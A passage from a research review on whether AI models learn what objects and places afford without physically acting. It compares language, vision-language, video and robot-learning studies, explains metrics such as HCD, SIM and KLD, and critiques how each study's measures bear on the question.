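*The Grounding Gap* compares what models can report when asked with what they mention unprompted. In its main experiments, people and 21 models listed four or five properties or situations they associated with a given word. The researchers sorted the answers into categories, such as what people sense and do, what they feel, social situations and verbal associations. They checked whether models used each category for the same words that people did.

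For abstract nouns, no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate above 0.9. The leading models listed more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. Models from different companies resembled one another more than they resembled people.

The same models did much better when asked to rate how strongly each word relates to a given property. The best correlation was 0.76, compared with a human maximum that the paper gives as 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another. The models had learned much of what people associate with these words but didn't produce it in the same way. Further evidence comes from two small models, in which some internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can isolate) matched people's ratings more closely than the models' own ratings did.

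The models also fell well short of people on concrete words, which are more relevant to containers and tools, although the paper treats this gap as specific to abstract words. The models' correlations for concrete words ranged from 0.29 to 0.53, against about 0.92 for people. Ratings of movement also remained weak in several of the strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 (0.39) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.12), but that scale concerns self-motion, so these results are little evidence of what models know about handling objects.

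A difference in associations isn't necessarily a mistake. A model that responds to "jar" with "lid" hasn't misunderstood jars any more than a person who thinks of jam. But the pattern also appears in tests where it lowers the score. GPT-4o missed substitutes that it could find when prompted to assess each object in turn, and GPT-5.2 often failed to choose uses that it had written down itself. The household robot would therefore need to do more than pass a quiz about choking hazards. Someone who asks it to tidy the living room won't mention marbles, so it has to identify the danger without a prompt.

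This failure doesn't clearly favour any of the three views. A model that gives the right answer when asked has already learned it from recordings, so acquiring that knowledge doesn't require acting. Acting might still make the knowledge easier to use at the right moment, but so might a better prompt or more training. In Gjerde and colleagues' first experiment, one extra instruction brought GPT-4o level with people. Similar instructions did little for the models in Qian and colleagues' test, so prompting doesn't reliably fix the failure.

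### What agreement with people can show

A low match between a model's ratings and people's doesn't show that the model misunderstands what objects are for. A man who has never been able to use a hammer might know what it is for and still give "hammer" an unusually low rating for hand actions.

A high correlation can also be misleading, because it shows that a model's ratings follow the same pattern as people's, not that the model gets the amounts right. If a model overestimated the weight of every mug by half, its estimates would still correlate perfectly with the true weights. A robot that relied on those estimates and could hold 700 g would not pick up a 500 g mug, because the estimate would be 750 g. Text also seems to provide the least information about amounts, as the studies of people born blind suggested.

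Problems with right and wrong answers avoid some of this, because whether a swimming cap holds water doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. They are better evidence, and they count against the strong claim that a learner must act before it can work out a new use for an object. They are still not ideal, because the official answers come from the judgement of researchers or GPT-5.2 rather than from physical tests.

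Matching people's judgements can be the wrong goal when the body in question isn't an average adult's. *Body Size as a Metric for the Affordable World*, a study in eLife, found that people's judgements of what they can do with objects change sharply when the objects reach about the size of the human body. This boundary moved when participants imagined having a body of a different size. ChatGPT's judgements showed a weaker boundary at about the same human scale. It had evidently learned this body-relative pattern from records of people's lives, so a model doesn't need a body to learn that such a boundary exists. But ChatGPT learned the boundary for human adults, and a robot the size of a cat would need a different one.

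## What image and video models know about the uses of objects and places

In a recent comparison with more than 2,000 people, models that learn from pictures as well as text did worst on what people can do with things. Learning from pictures might be expected to help, because photographs show much that people seldom write down, such as the width of a doorway or the shape of a handle.

### Describing what someone could do in a place

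Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, collected descriptions of 40 photographs of everyday places from 2,043 people and 18 vision-language models. The photographs came from the researchers' unpublished collection, so the models can't have trained on them. The 15 tasks fell into five groups. Three tasks concerned affordances: listing what someone might do in the place, telling a blind person how to walk through it, and saying where someone could sit down to rest. The other groups covered general knowledge (such as naming the objects), the senses, emotional reactions and predictions.

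Many of these tasks have no single right answer, so the researchers measured how close the models' descriptions came to people's. They used software that converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. They then calculated a human-calibrated distance (HCD) for each photograph and task:

$$\text{HCD} = \frac{d - LB}{UB - LB}$$

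Here $d$ is the typical distance between a model's descriptions and people's. The lower bound $LB$ is how far one person's description usually is from the average of the other people's. The upper bound $UB$ is roughly how far people's descriptions of one photograph can be from those of a different one. If the bounds for a photograph of a church are 0.3 and 0.8, and a model's descriptions are 0.4 away from people's, the model's score is (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2. A score of 0 would mean that the model was as close to people as they are to one another, and a score of 1 would mean that its descriptions were roughly as far from people's as descriptions of a different photograph can be.

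On the affordance tasks, models scored 0.178 higher (further from people) than their average on the other four groups of tasks. Better prompts brought them closer to people on emotions, the senses and predictions, but the researchers detected no such gain for affordances. They also detected no improvement on affordances in newer models, though this finding is less firm because the estimated trend was towards improvement and narrowly missed statistical significance. Newer models did not detectably improve at general knowledge or predictions either. The newest models tested included GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, so the study can't show whether the gap remains in current models.

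### Six explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues then tested six possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompts left little room for answers | Compared the length of prompts across tasks | No reliable difference |
| Models were less certain about affordances | Counted hedging words such as "maybe" | No more hedging than in other tasks |
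| Models gave stock answers | Counted how often models' answers varied less than people's | Less often than for emotions, the senses and predictions |
| Models couldn't make out the layout | Replaced the photographs with detailed written descriptions | No help with walking, and worse answers about sitting |
| Models didn't adopt a position in the scene | Told them that they were standing where the camera was | A small improvement, mainly for sitting |
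| Captions contain little about affordances | Analysed two collections of about 12 million captions each | Slightly fewer affordance words, rarely addressed to a reader |

For the layout test, one of the researchers wrote descriptions that included distances, such as an altar about 25 metres away and up two shallow steps. Six models answered the questions about walking and sitting from these descriptions alone, and their average score rose from 0.16 to 0.22. Another 800 people did the same tasks from the same text and scored 0.11. The researchers concluded that the text contained enough information for people, so image processing could not be the models' only problem.

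The people's score also shows a problem with the measure. People who read the descriptions knew as much about sitting and walking as people who saw the photographs, yet they scored 0.11 overall and 0.18 on walking. The models scored 0.16 with the photographs. A gap that large can evidently arise when two groups notice different details, even if both understand what a person can do.

The analysis of captions tested whether people leave the obvious unsaid. The researchers chose 40 words connected with affordances and 40 equally common words for emotions. Emotion words made up 52% of the matches in one caption collection and 56% in the other, but only 36% in WikiHow, a website of practical instructions. The biggest difference was in "you" and "your", which were about 90 percentage points more common in the WikiHow sentences. Captions may mention a path through a forest, but they seldom include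 an instruction to walk along it.

The models may still have seen such sentences, because vision-language models usually build on language models, which learn from a great deal of ordinary text, including instructions. It may matter, though, that the instructions and the pictures mostly came from different places, since a model then has to connect the two itself. The researchers considered the difference in vocabulary too small to explain the gap.

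The main objection to the study is that it scored how closely answers matched people's descriptions, not whether they were correct. If most people chose the sofa, a model that suggested a sturdy low wall would score worse, although the wall would hold a tired visitor just as well. A model that listed 20 things to do in a thrift shop could score worse than one that listed three, even if all 20 were possible. The models wrote about four times as much as people, but they did so in every group of tasks, so length alone can't explain why affordances were harder.

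Serious mismatches are harder to dismiss. Scores above 1 made up 6.2% of the affordance results, compared with 1.2% for general knowledge. But the figure for the senses was higher, at 8.6%, and a refusal to answer could also produce a score above 1.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that learning affordances may require experience of moving through three-dimensional space. Their results are consistent with this, but they didn't test a model that had such experience. They also can't tell whether movement itself is needed or whether seeing a place from several angles is enough, which video filmed by someone walking would provide.

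### Scoring the right place to hold a mug

Affordance detection is the narrower task of marking where on an object or in a scene an action is possible. Given a picture of a mug and the word "hold", a system should mark the handle, and for "drink" it should mark the rim. Researchers compare its output with regions that people marked.

When people mark exact outlines, the usual score is intersection over union, the area that both the person and the system marked divided by the area that either marked. If each marks 100 pixels and they agree on 80, together they have marked 120, so the score is 80/120, or 67%.

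Many uses have no sharp edge, since the middle of a handle is a better place to hold than its end. Some datasets therefore contain heat maps, in which each pixel $i$ has a value and all the values add up to 1. If $t_i$ is the value derived from people's judgements and $p_i$ is the system's, two common scores are similarity (SIM), for which higher is better, and Kullback–Leibler divergence (KLD), for which lower is better:

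$$\text{SIM} = \sum_i \min(t_i, p_i) \qquad \text{KLD} = \sum_i t_i \ln\frac{t_i}{p_i}$$

If a picture is divided into four squares and the handle covers the first two equally, people's values for the squares are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. A system that predicts 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 has a SIM of 0.8 and a KLD of about 0.22. A system that puts everything on the first square has a SIM of 0.5 and an infinite KLD, though in practice programs add a tiny number to keep the KLD finite. KLD therefore rises sharply when a system leaves out part of the region, even if the part it marks is a good place to hold.

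Another score, normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), measures how many standard deviations the system's values inside the correct region are, on average, above its mean for the whole picture. Researchers also use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random pixel inside the region gets a higher value than one outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

These scores come closer to measuring correctness than similarity between descriptions does, but they still rely on human opinion. The people who mark the mug's handle assume it will be held by hand, and nobody lifts the mug to check whether they marked the right part.

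### Affordances in models trained for other purposes

Some image models contain information about where actions are possible, although nobody trained them to mark those places. In *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models*, Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) looked for two kinds of this information: the shape of an object's parts and where someone touches them during an action.

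To study shape, they left several image models unchanged and trained only a single simple layer on top of each to mark seven affordances. Models that had done better in earlier tests of three-dimensional shape also did better here. The best were from the DINO family, which learns from images without captions or labels. Adding estimates of depth and surface direction helped CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, but made little difference to DINOv2, which apparently already represented much of this information.

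In another test, the researchers took the part of DINO's representation that corresponded to a mug's handle and looked for similar patterns elsewhere. When a scene contained only simple ring shapes, all the rings matched, whatever their colour or material. When the rings belonged to complete objects, those that weren't part of a cup matched much less strongly. So DINO represents shape, but the kind of object it recognises can override the shape. That could be a drawback in a test of novel uses, where someone might need a ring on something other than a cup.

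To find where a hand would touch an object, Zhang and colleagues used Flux, an image generator trained on pictures and text. They gave a version of Flux a picture of a knife and prompted it to add a hand holding the knife. They then mapped how strongly each part of the picture was linked to the word "hold" inside the model. The most strongly linked parts were mostly plausible places to put a hand, sometimes even when the model failed to draw one. The researchers combined the two kinds of information, without further training, by selecting the DINO shape pattern that best matched Flux's map for the verb.

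Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used image models to produce training data in *UAD* ("unsupervised affordance distillation"). They made pictures of 206 virtual objects from 14 angles each and used DINOv2 to divide the objects into regions. GPT-4o then suggested tasks for each object and matched each task with a region, such as drinking with the rim of a coffee mug. The researchers used these matches to train a small addition to DINOv2. On new pictures of virtual objects, including unfamiliar kinds, the trained model had an AUC of at least 0.92 when its predictions were compared with the regions people marked.

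The table compares these methods on AGD20K, a collection of images with heat maps for human activities. AffordanceLLM learned from marked regions, while LOCATE learned from photographs of people using objects, labelled with the action but not its exact location.

| Method | Trained on affordance labels? | KLD (lower is better) | SIM (higher is better) | NSS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
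| AffordanceLLM | Yes, with regions | 1.463 | 0.377 | 1.070 |
| LOCATE | Yes, without regions | 1.405 | 0.372 | 1.157 |
| Flux alone | No | 1.825 | 0.271 | 1.050 |
| Flux and DINO | No | 1.493 | 0.326 | 1.090 |
| UAD | Only labels from other models | 1.878 | 0.407 | 1.092 |

The methods without human affordance labels come close to the others, and UAD has the best SIM. UAD also has the worst KLD, because it marks small, precise areas while the heat maps are spread out. None of the results in the table depended on a system that acted, but some of the information came from human action, since Flux presumably learned where hands go from pictures of people holding things.

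Some of the success may also come from finding a part that the instruction names, which a system can do without knowing what the part is for. Tang and colleagues tested UAD on pictures from real robot experiments, after adding detail to the instructions. One instruction, for example, mentioned the rim of the pot. UAD had an AUC of 0.840 and CLIP was at chance, with 0.500, but OpenSeeD, a program that outlines whatever a phrase names, had 0.836.

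### Getting more out of CLIP

CLIP's poor result doesn't necessarily mean that it has nothing to offer. Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, adapted it to judge whether an object in a picture is movable, supportable and so on. CLIP represents pictures and phrases as points in the same space. If $z_a$ is the point for "movable", $z_{\bar{a}}$ the point for its opposite and $z$ the point for the picture, then the picture's position between the two is

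$$\lambda = \frac{(z - z_{\bar{a}}) \cdot (z_a - z_{\bar{a}})}{\lVert z_a - z_{\bar{a}} \rVert^2}$$

The value is 0 at the opposite and 1 at "movable", and the system answers yes if it is above one half.

With the original CLIP, this method was right 48% of the time, which is about chance. After CLIP was trained further on labelled pictures, the method was right 94% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-5.4. It also reached 86% on new kinds of object. But on affordances that weren't in the extra training, it was right only about 60% of the time, while GPT-5.4 scored between 82% and 85%. CLIP seems to have learned the particular affordances in the labels rather than a general ability to judge what things allow. In a separate test, however, just 16 labelled examples of a new affordance raised average accuracy from about 70% to over 92%.

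GPT-5.4's scores on the unfamiliar affordances may also overstate its ability. In one of the two tests, an older model called ViLT was right only 18% of the time. These were yes-or-no questions, so reversing all of ViLT's answers would have given 82%, nearly as good as GPT-5.4's 85%. This could happen if most of the questions had the same correct answer.

Siva and colleagues define affordances as depending on both the object and the robot, but the system receives only a picture and the name of the affordance. It therefore can't give different answers about the same cart for a strong robot and a weak one.

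### Choosing an object for an unusual job

*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests models on unusual uses of objects, rather than ordinary ones such as holding a mug by its handle. Its benchmark is a visual version of the team's earlier CreativityBench. Each of the 333 tasks starts with a generated picture of a scene. The model can request a closer view of an object or one of its parts before it answers, and it must name both the right object and the right part.

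The best model without special training, Qwen3-VL-32B, succeeded in 24.0% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 chose the right object in 43.5% but succeeded in only 19.2%, and it examined fewer than two objects on average before answering. The small Qwen3-VL-8B examined about three times as many objects and also succeeded in 19.2%, so examining more objects didn't ensure success. Models generally did worse in scenes where several objects had similar uses, but they hardly searched any longer there.

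As with the text version, a low score is weak evidence that models lack something people have. The official answers come from the same database, so a model may again lose marks for a good alternative. The generated pictures may also fail to show a decisive detail clearly.

Qian and colleagues created records of successful searches, in which each step explained what the picture showed and whether a part would do the job, and trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to imitate them. They then trained the model to prefer sound steps to misleading ones, such as a step that claimed a property the object didn't have. On a test where all the scenes and objects were new to it, the model's success rate rose from 15.6% to 41.7%, and it needed about six turns per task instead of 19.

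One task was to stop a metal towel hook from denting a painted wall. The original 8B model chose a towel because it was soft. The trained version also considered the towel but chose the rubber pads on the ends of a shower rod, which would stay in place under the hook. In another task, hair and soap had blocked a narrow slot in a sink. The original models chose blades, and the trained 4B model chose the plastic comb from a beard trimmer, which could loosen the hair without cutting anyone.

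All of this training was passive, so the improvement counts against the idea that a model has to handle objects before it can get better at finding new uses for them. But part of the improvement may be specific to the benchmark, since the training examples came from the same database and followed the same format. The training also taught the model when to stop searching, which is useful but isn't knowledge about materials such as rubber or soap.

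### Predicting what happens next

Still images don't show what happens when an object moves. In *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations*, Merullo, Eickhoff and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could learn affordances just by predicting motion. In a simulated room, a random force pushed or threw one of 39 objects, and the model predicted where the object would go. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states to judge whether the object could roll, slide, stack, contain things, bounce or fit in a grasping hand.

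The classifier did better than chance even for stacking and containing, which the model had never observed. The way an object tumbles evidently gives some clue to its shape, which in turn gives some clue to what else the object can do. The model also learned passively, but from random pushes, which are more informative than a cook's choice of which pan to grasp.

The format of the data mattered more than the training. In the main comparison, models given the object's three-dimensional position scored 4 to 11 percentage points higher than one that learned from ordinary video. Even an untrained network with three-dimensional input did better than the video model. When a ball rolls, a point on its edge rises and falls while its centre stays level, so rolling can almost be identified from the coordinates alone. Merullo and colleagues therefore provide only modest evidence that predicting motion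 teaches affordances, and better evidence that flat video makes them harder to learn, at least for a small model.

Video generators have since learned from far more footage. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a starting picture and an instruction, and it generated an eight-second video that began with that picture. The 62 tasks in the broad part of the study included showing which objects fit into a backpack, how to pick something up, how to use a tool and how to roll a burrito. Veo 3 had no training specific to these tasks, but it could do many of them at least some of the time. It failed at others that need careful planning, including folding laundry and moving a sofa through a small door.

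The researchers made 12 videos for each task and judged the results themselves. They took a single success as a sign that the model had the ability. That is a low bar, because a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 72% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts:

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 0.72$$

One good video in 12 suggests that Veo 3 has learned something about how people roll burritos. That success rate would be of little use to a robot unless something else could pick out the good video. Some of the knowledge may also have come from text, because a language model rewrote the instructions before Veo 3 received them. Wiedemer and colleagues checked this for mazes, symmetry and robot navigation by giving the picture to a language model without Veo 3. The language model could not solve those tasks reliably, but the check did not cover burrito rolling.

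The separate, more systematic tests didn't cover affordances either, but they show how fast video models were improving. Given ten attempts at each small maze, Veo 2 solved 14% of them, and Veo 3, released a few months later, solved 78%.

A convincing video is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, because Veo 3 could show a hand twisting the lid off a jar without representing how much force that takes.

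### Places in brains and networks

The results for objects are more encouraging than Rosenberg and colleagues' results for places. Brain studies are one way to find out whether places are a special problem. For each pair of pictures, researchers compare the difference in the brain activity they produce with the difference in an image model's internal states. If the differences match, the brain and the model may organise scenes in similar ways.

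*Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior, brains, and deep neural networks* (Bartnik et al., 2025) compared people and models on six ways of moving through a place, such as walking, swimming and climbing. Activity in scene-responsive areas of people's visual cortex reflected which of these movements a place allowed, independently of the objects, materials and type of scene in the picture, and regardless of the task people were doing in the scanner.

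Networks trained to classify objects or scenes, or to do various other visual tasks, matched people less well on ways of moving than on objects. Training networks directly on affordance labels brought them closer to people's judgements, as did using language-based representations centred on affordances, but none matched people fully. The improvement came from more and better passive data, which fits the passive-data view, while the remaining gap is compatible with the other views.

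Earlier studies conflict. In *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, Bonner and Epstein (2018) found that a network trained only to classify scenes predicted activity in a brain area that represents where a person can and cannot move. By contrast, *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity* reports that what people can do in a scene strongly influenced how they sorted pictures of scenes, but that network features best explained activity in scene-selective brain areas, where functions explained nothing extra. The studies may disagree because they measured different things. An open doorway and a blocked one differ in visible shape, so a scene classifier may represent the difference without any knowledge of walking, whereas a lake's outline is not enough to determine whether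 someone can swim in it.

A similar mismatch appears for objects. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, networks reproduced how part of the visual cortex separates animate from inanimate things, but not how it arranges objects by their connection with action.

A mismatch with the brain doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge. It might represent a lake mainly as water and still correctly classify it as a place where a person can swim. The patterns in people's brains could also have developed partly from watching, as with the scans of people born without hands.

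In the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), Iris Groen, one of the researchers in Bartnik's study, gives the example of a self-driving car that must tell a bike path from a driveway. A car may be physically able to drive on both, so the difference lies partly in what people have agreed each is for, as with the watering can and the soup.

### Why models can do well at one test and badly at another

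The tests give models different amounts of help, which partly explains the apparent contradiction between the positive and negative results. In affordance detection, the question includes the action, and the picture usually shows the object clearly. A model asked what someone might do in a room has to think of the actions itself, choose among many objects and decide what is worth mentioning. Text-only models also did better when the question directed them to the relevant knowledge.

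The studies also differ in whether they test a model's internal states or its outputs. A layer trained on DINO's internal states can use information that DINO has no way to output. CLIP needed extra training before it could answer correctly, and that training may have added new knowledge as well as made existing knowledge usable. Rosenberg and colleagues compared only written descriptions, and they acknowledge that models might represent affordances without expressing them.

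Places may also be harder than objects because the size of the body matters more. A mug's handle is visible whatever the size of the person who will hold it, but a ledge is a good seat only if it is the right height for the person sitting down. A single photograph often leaves the ledge's real size unclear. The instruction about the camera's position helped mainly with sitting, which suggests that some of the difficulty was in placing a person in the scene. This fits the mixed view, although the improvement was small and came from a sentence in the prompt, not from acting.

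DINO, Flux and UAD show that a system can tell which part of an object serves a purpose without first having acted, at least for common objects and human hands. The evidence is much weaker for other bodies, because the people who marked the correct regions were thinking of their own bodies. A robot with a suction cup might do better to lift a mug by its smooth side, but these benchmarks would count that as an error.

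The tests also provide little evidence about whether models can recognize hazards. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how safe people would feel walking alone in each place. On the group of questions that included this one, models' answers were not reliably further from people's than on questions about general knowledge. But judging how safe a dark street feels is different from noticing that a marble on the carpet is a hazard. A map that marks a knife's blade for "cut" shows which part could hurt someone, but to decide whether the knife is a hazard, the robot would also have to know whether the baby can reach it.

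## What robots gain from acting after learning from video

Researchers can test the mixed view quantitatively by training a robot on a known amount of video, adding a known amount of robot data and counting how often it succeeds. The results mostly favour using both. But in most recent studies, the robot data comes from people steering robots by remote control. A model trained on this data learns which commands had which effects, but it chose none of the commands. These studies therefore provide more evidence about the value of recorded actions than about the value of acting.

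### Grasping and poking

An older method relied on acting. In 2016, Lerrel Pinto and Abhinav Gupta had a robot make about 50,000 attempts to grasp objects on a table, over 700 hours. The robot closed its gripper at some spot and angle, then used its sensors to check whether it was holding anything. A neural network learned from the results to predict which grasps would work. That year, Pulkit Agrawal and colleagues had a robot poke objects more than 100,000 times, and it learned to choose pokes that would move an object to a given place. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the outcome of each attempt serves as the label, so nobody has to mark by hand where an object can be grasped.

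Random attempts provide good causal evidence, as in the example of the hot pans, and the robot records its failures too. But the attempts cover a narrow range of behaviour. Ye and colleagues describe early robot datasets as large numbers of trials of a few behaviours, often with scripted controllers in controlled settings. A robot that moves at random will almost never unscrew a lid and pour soup into a jar, so it has little chance of discovering what jars are for.

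Vision-Robotics Bridge, which Shikhar Bahl and colleagues presented in 2023, used video to narrow the range of actions a robot had to try. They took first-person films of people in kitchens and extracted the points where hands touched objects and the paths the hands took afterwards. They then trained a model to predict both from a picture. A robot facing a drawer could start by reaching for the handle and pulling, and improve with practice. Larger video models have since overtaken this approach, but it already split learning between video and practice, as the mixed view suggests.

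### V-JEPA 2 in three steps

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that learned mostly by watching. It first trained on over a million hours of internet video and a million photographs. The researchers hid patches of each clip, and the model predicted a compressed description of each missing patch instead of the exact pixels. This let it ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

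The model learned a fair amount about what people do with things. The researchers showed it videos of people cooking that stopped one second before the next action. A small classifier trained on the model's internal states included the right action in its top five guesses about 40% of the time, out of more than 3,500 possible actions. But the model could not yet predict what a given command to a robot would do.

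In the second step, the researchers left the video model unchanged and trained a smaller predictor on just under 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset in which people steer a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. Each action consisted of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opened or closed. The predictor learned to forecast the next frame from the current one and the action. Some of the recordings showed failed attempts, which were not labeled as such. The video model had been trained on about 16,000 hours of video for each hour of robot data.

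In the third step the robot planned, without further training. A person supplied a picture of the desired result, and the robot looked for the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that would make the scene look most like it:

$$\mathcal{E}(a_1, \dots, a_T) = \lVert P(a_1, \dots, a_T;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $z$ is the model's description of the current scene, $s$ is the state of the gripper, $P$ is the predicted scene after the actions, and $z_g$ is the description of the goal picture. A lower $\mathcal{E}$ means a closer match. In the timed tests, the robot predicted the results of 800 candidate actions, sampled new ones close to the best of them, and repeated this for ten rounds. It then carried out one action and looked again. This took about 16 seconds per action.

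The researchers tested the model in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid. The table compares its success rates over 20 trials per task with those of Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot data | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
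| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did better than Octo with much less robot data, since Octo had trained on over a million robot recordings and then on all of Droid. That doesn't prove the video made the difference, because V-JEPA 2 planned its actions while Octo imitated recorded ones. The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video and then on Droid. It never picked up and placed either object, although it could evaluate only a tenth as many candidate actions at a time as V-JEPA 2. How a model learns from video and uses it evidently matters, as well as how much video it trains on.

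The 62 hours of robot data recorded another agent's actions. V-JEPA 2 chose actions only during the tests, and those actions did not change the model. It also didn't have to work out which object was right for the goal, which is the question that matters most for function-based concepts. Someone else had already chosen the cup, and the goal picture showed where V-JEPA 2 had to move it.

### How much robot data video can replace

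*JEPA-VLA* (2026) measures more directly how much robot data can be saved by learning from video. It adds V-JEPA 2's internal states to a vision-language-action model, which takes camera pictures and an instruction and produces robot movements. On a real-world task, putting a yellow bowl on a plate, the combined model outperformed the original while using only a fifth as many robot recordings as the original. This was one simple task, so the saving may not hold for others.

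Training on more video doesn't always improve robot planning. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) examines models that infer unlabeled actions in ordinary video from the changes between frames. With more video, the models predicted natural scenes better, but their performance at planning robot actions showed no significant trend. One explanation in the paper is that the robot tests involved only simple actions, which a model may learn from a modest amount of video.

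*V-JEPA Policy* (2026), one of several successors to V-JEPA 2, uses a later version of the video model in a system that takes instructions in words instead of goal pictures. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) keeps the goal picture but uses 6,692 hours of robot data with recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, about 108 times as much as V-JEPA 2 had. On a real arm, its largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them in 27%. V-JEPA 2's pick-and-place rate was higher, but V-JEPA 2 also received pictures of the intermediate stages.

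Zholus and colleagues also trained models of many sizes and found that prediction error $L$ falls with the computing power $C$ used in training:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

$A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe the shape of the curve, and $E$ is the error that no amount of computing power would remove. In simulated kitchens, the models first learned to move the arm, then to move it while holding something, then to reach around an obstacle. They learned to push an object towards a target last, and no model trained with fewer than about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations managed it. The effects of actions on objects, which function-based concepts depend on, were therefore among the hardest things to learn, but the models did learn them from recordings.

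The models' error was already close to $E$, so longer training of the same kind would have reduced it little. Training them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, with sharper pictures, also lowered $E$, so part of the apparent limit of the recordings came from the training method.

Human video can still be useful once a robot has demonstrations of its own. In *JEPA-ICL* (2026), a robot watches a person do a task and then does it. On tasks it had trained on, seeing the video raised its success rate by 8.0 percentage points. On new tasks, after it had also trained on ten robot demonstrations of each, the video added 6.5 points.

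### Where a person would hold a mug

Datasets for affordance detection usually record where people think a hand should go. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (Yaseen, Thill and Raja, 2026) tested whether a robot can use these locations. The researchers simulated one robot arm with two grippers, one that opens to 85 mm and one that opens to 140 mm. People had marked where to grasp various household objects and where to wrap a hand around them. The researchers placed each object in 200 positions, and the simulated robot tried to pick it up at each marked point from five directions. They kept a mark only if at least one attempt lifted the object stably.

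Many marks did not transfer to the grippers. A person's hand and the wide gripper can both wrap around a coffee can about 102 mm wide, but the narrow gripper can't. Of six rounded objects the researchers list, the narrow gripper could wrap around two and the wide one around five. A large pitcher was too big for both.

Yaseen and colleagues conclude that human marks are not enough and that a model also needs results from the robot. The first claim is well supported, since a gripper can't hold something wider than its opening, but the second is less certain. They identified suitable objects by comparing sizes with gripper openings, which a model could do from a written description without any trials. Their main comparison removed only a 21-number description of the robot, while the model still learned from the simulated attempts. Including the description improved the overlap with the correct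 regions by just 1.18 percentage points. They did not test a model trained on the human marks alone, so the study doesn't show how much the attempts added.

The robot tried only points that people had marked, and the researchers treated the rest of each object as unsuitable. Execution data could therefore rule out marked points but not identify new ones. The method would miss a way of holding a mug that might work for a gripper but would be awkward for a hand.

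Yaseen and colleagues trained a model on one gripper and tested it on the other. For wrapping, the model trained on the wide gripper had a 63% overlap with the correct regions for the narrow one. The overlap was only 27% in the opposite direction, because the narrow gripper had rarely managed to wrap around anything and so provided few successful examples. The action-required view tends to overlook this limitation of learning by acting. A weak or clumsy agent gets little evidence about what stronger agents can do, and a robot that shares a home with people needs to know that too.

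### When human video helps and when it hurts

*AffordanceWAM* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varied human video and affordance labels separately, which few robotics studies do. One part of its model predicts what the camera will see next, and the other produces the robot's movements. Human video trains only the first part, so the robot can't simply copy a person's hand movements. In some versions, the first part also predicts maps, based on people's annotations, of the object and region that matter for the task.

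The human video totaled more than 300 hours, and the robot data consisted of about 400,000 recordings. The researchers then trained the models further on robot demonstrations of the test tasks. The table shows their results in two simulated settings.

| Training data | RoboCasa: household tasks completed | CALVIN: tasks completed in a row, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data | 57.3% | 3.75 |
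| Robot data and human video | 55.1% | 3.68 |
| Robot data with affordance maps | 63.7% | 3.91 |
| Robot data and human video, both with affordance maps | 69.4% | 4.22 |

Human video raised the robot's success rate on household tasks by 5.7 points when combined with the maps, but lowered it slightly without them. Each figure is an average of three separately trained models whose results differed by only about a point, so the small decline is probably real. You et al. attribute the decline to differences in appearance between people and robots. A model trained only to predict pictures may learn mostly about details such as sleeves and skin, while the maps direct its training toward the handle.

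This fits well with Yaseen and colleagues' finding that human marks don't transfer directly. In AffordanceWAM, the marks indicate which part of the scene will matter, and the robot learns how to move from recordings of robots. But the study doesn't show what a robot could do without learning from video, because even the versions without the extra human video started from a video generator already trained on a large amount of footage.

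The benefit grew with the amount of human video. With the robot data held constant, the success rate rose from 63.7% with no human video to 65.2% with 60% of the video and 69.4% with all of it. Most of the gain came from the last 40%, and the success rate had not levelled off. You et al. suggest that the video has to cover enough objects and situations before its benefit outweighs the differences between human and robot bodies.

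Other 2026 work trains on human video at a larger scale. According to You and colleagues, EgoScale showed that robots can benefit from large collections of first-person video, but it converts people's hand movements into robot movements and then needs matched recordings of people and robots. *HumanScale*, cited in *LD4WAM* (2026), claims in its title that such video can outperform real-robot data for pretraining. That claim covers only pretraining, so a robot may still need data from its own body later.

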